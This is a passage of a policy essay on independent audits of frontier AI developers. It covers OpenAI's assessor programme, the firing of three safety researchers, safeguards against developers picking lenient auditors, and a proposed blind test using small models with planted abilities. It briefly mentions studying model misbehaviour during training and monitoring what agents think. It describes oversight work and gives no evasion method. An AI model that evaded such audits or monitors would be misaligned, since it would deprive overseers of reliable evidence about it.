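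METR has more freedom over its method. It will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It will help monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

A ban on payment would not loosen OpenAI's control over these assessments. Transluce takes no money, yet it cannot publish results about internal models.

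Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

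Developers can also dictate how much time auditors get. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its work, so the deadline partly determined the method.

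### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry. In a statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking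 too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three fired researchers warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not publish the evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

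Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company can legitimately protect its secrets, and employees who talk to an auditor are not entitled to share everything. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over such contact may say less to the next auditor, even if the dismissals were justified. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. METR was among the four assessors in November, though with a narrower role than it had proposed.

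With written rules about what employees may tell an auditor, staff would know which conversations were safe, and the company could more easily show that someone had broken the rules. Someone outside the company would still need to judge disputes over individual cases.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard covers the choice of auditor, the payment, the access and the publication of results.

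| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial ties and result-based fees | Direct rewards for a favourable result | Choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one |
| Public register of auditors | Audits by firms that have not enrolled | Choose among the registered firms |
| Pooled fund that selects and pays auditors | Direct payment and selection by the developer | Limit access, or stop contributing if the fund is voluntary |
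| Assignment by a public body | Shopping for an auditor | Give an unwelcome auditor little help |
| Right to publish | Suppression of unfavourable findings | Limit what the auditor sees, or redact the evidence |

Bans on financial ties are the easiest to adopt, and the Illinois law already includes them. They would have prevented some of the abuses in Gujarat, where plants could make payment conditional on the report. But auditors under these bans still hope for repeat business, and even those who refuse payment can have other reasons to please developers. METR charged OpenAI nothing for the Hugging Face inquiry, but NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages it to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at these companies.

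California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol on a new state register and give people a way to report misconduct by those on it. A register could make it easier to spot an auditor that passes nearly every client. On its own, though, it would do little to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and it might even help them find the most lenient one. The register would be more useful if auditors also had to report their fees and hours worked. In Gujarat, audit prices were a sign of trouble even before anyone checked the readings.

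*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. Even $10 million would pay for up to ten audits at AAL-2, the assurance level that costs about $1 million or more per audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and rotate the auditors, and outline approved methods. It would therefore decide part of the method, and companies would have a strong interest in who sat on its board.

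A company that disliked its auditor could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. The Gujarat experiment does not show how serious this problem would be, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. A compulsory levy would solve the problem but would need a law.

The most direct way to keep developers from shopping for an auditor is to have a public body assign one. Officials could still choose an auditor for political reasons, so it would be safer to draw one at random from a list of qualified firms without recent ties to the developer. Even a list of three would help, because the developer could no longer count on getting the firm it wanted.

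A right to publish matters most after the audit. In New York City, several employers paid for audits of their hiring software and then declined to post them. An auditor that can publish without permission can prevent this. Apollo and Transluce have only part of this right, but they can tell readers that restrictions affected their conclusions. A developer could still end the contract before the auditor had anything to publish, so a law should also require both sides to disclose any audit that stops early.

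### Reputation, access and skill

Defenders of the current arrangement reply that auditors have reputations to protect. METR and Apollo have little to offer except their credibility, and other researchers read their reports closely. The two groups also publish findings that cause trouble for the industry. In November, a METR report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR.

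A reputation for strictness is valuable only if the people who choose the auditor want strictness. In Gujarat, the plants were the customers, and a reputation for leniency brought in work. The regulator barely reviewed the reports, because it already assumed they were unreliable. Today's AI evaluators have less incentive to be lenient, because their reports are mostly public and several of them do not depend on fees from developers. When Illinois begins to require yearly audits in 2028, commercial firms will probably enter the market, and developers will be their customers. Reputation may become a weaker safeguard just as audits become more common. Detailed public reports would help to preserve that safeguard, because experts could see when a firm had chosen an easy test.

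Access is a harder problem for those who want a public body to assign auditors. A pollution auditor needs standard equipment and a few days a year at a factory, while Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months with help from the people who train the models. A developer is likely to share more with an evaluator it trusts than with one assigned to it. It could answer an assigned auditor slowly and volunteer nothing without breaking the law. Such an auditor would need a much broader legal right of access than the Illinois law provides, and a regulator willing to enforce it.

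Qualified auditors are also scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in assessing the safety of complex systems, added that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with any past connection to the companies could rule out most of the competent auditors, and choosing at random from all auditors could assign a cyberattack specialist to judge a biology trial. A public body would do better to keep a separate list of auditors for each kind of danger and exclude only those with recent or substantial ties.

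### Planting faults for hired and assigned auditors to find

Researchers could test whether letting auditors choose their own methods is dangerous in itself or only when the developer chooses the auditor. They could do this by combining the Gujarat experiment with a blind test of auditors on small models with planted abilities. Separate teams would play the models' developers. Each team would earn a bonus if the audit cleared its model, which would give it a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

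Half of the developer teams would choose and pay their auditor, and the other half would have to accept one drawn at random and paid from a central pool. Within each half, the researchers would compare a common protocol with auditors' own methods by counting how often each group of auditors missed the planted ability.

If auditors who set their own methods missed more problems than those using common tests, but only when developers chose the auditors, lawmakers could leave auditors their discretion and change how developers hire them. If they missed more whether developers chose them or not, the case for common tests would be much stronger. If assigned auditors missed more than chosen ones, the worries about access and skill would be justified.

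If the true rates of missed faults in the experiment were 29% and 6%, like the rates of false reports in Gujarat, researchers would need about 42 audits in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten frontier developers, each audited once a year, would take more than eight years to provide those 84 audits, so the researchers would have to use small models. They would need even more audits to compare all four combinations reliably.

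Regulators could collect evidence from real audits much sooner. From 2028, Illinois could pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests in its yearly audits and, in a few cases, to examine the same danger using the team's own method. If the second team found more problems at developers that had recently changed auditors, that would suggest developers were shopping for lenient auditors. If it rarely found anything the first auditor had missed, developers would have a much better argument for continuing to choose their own auditors.
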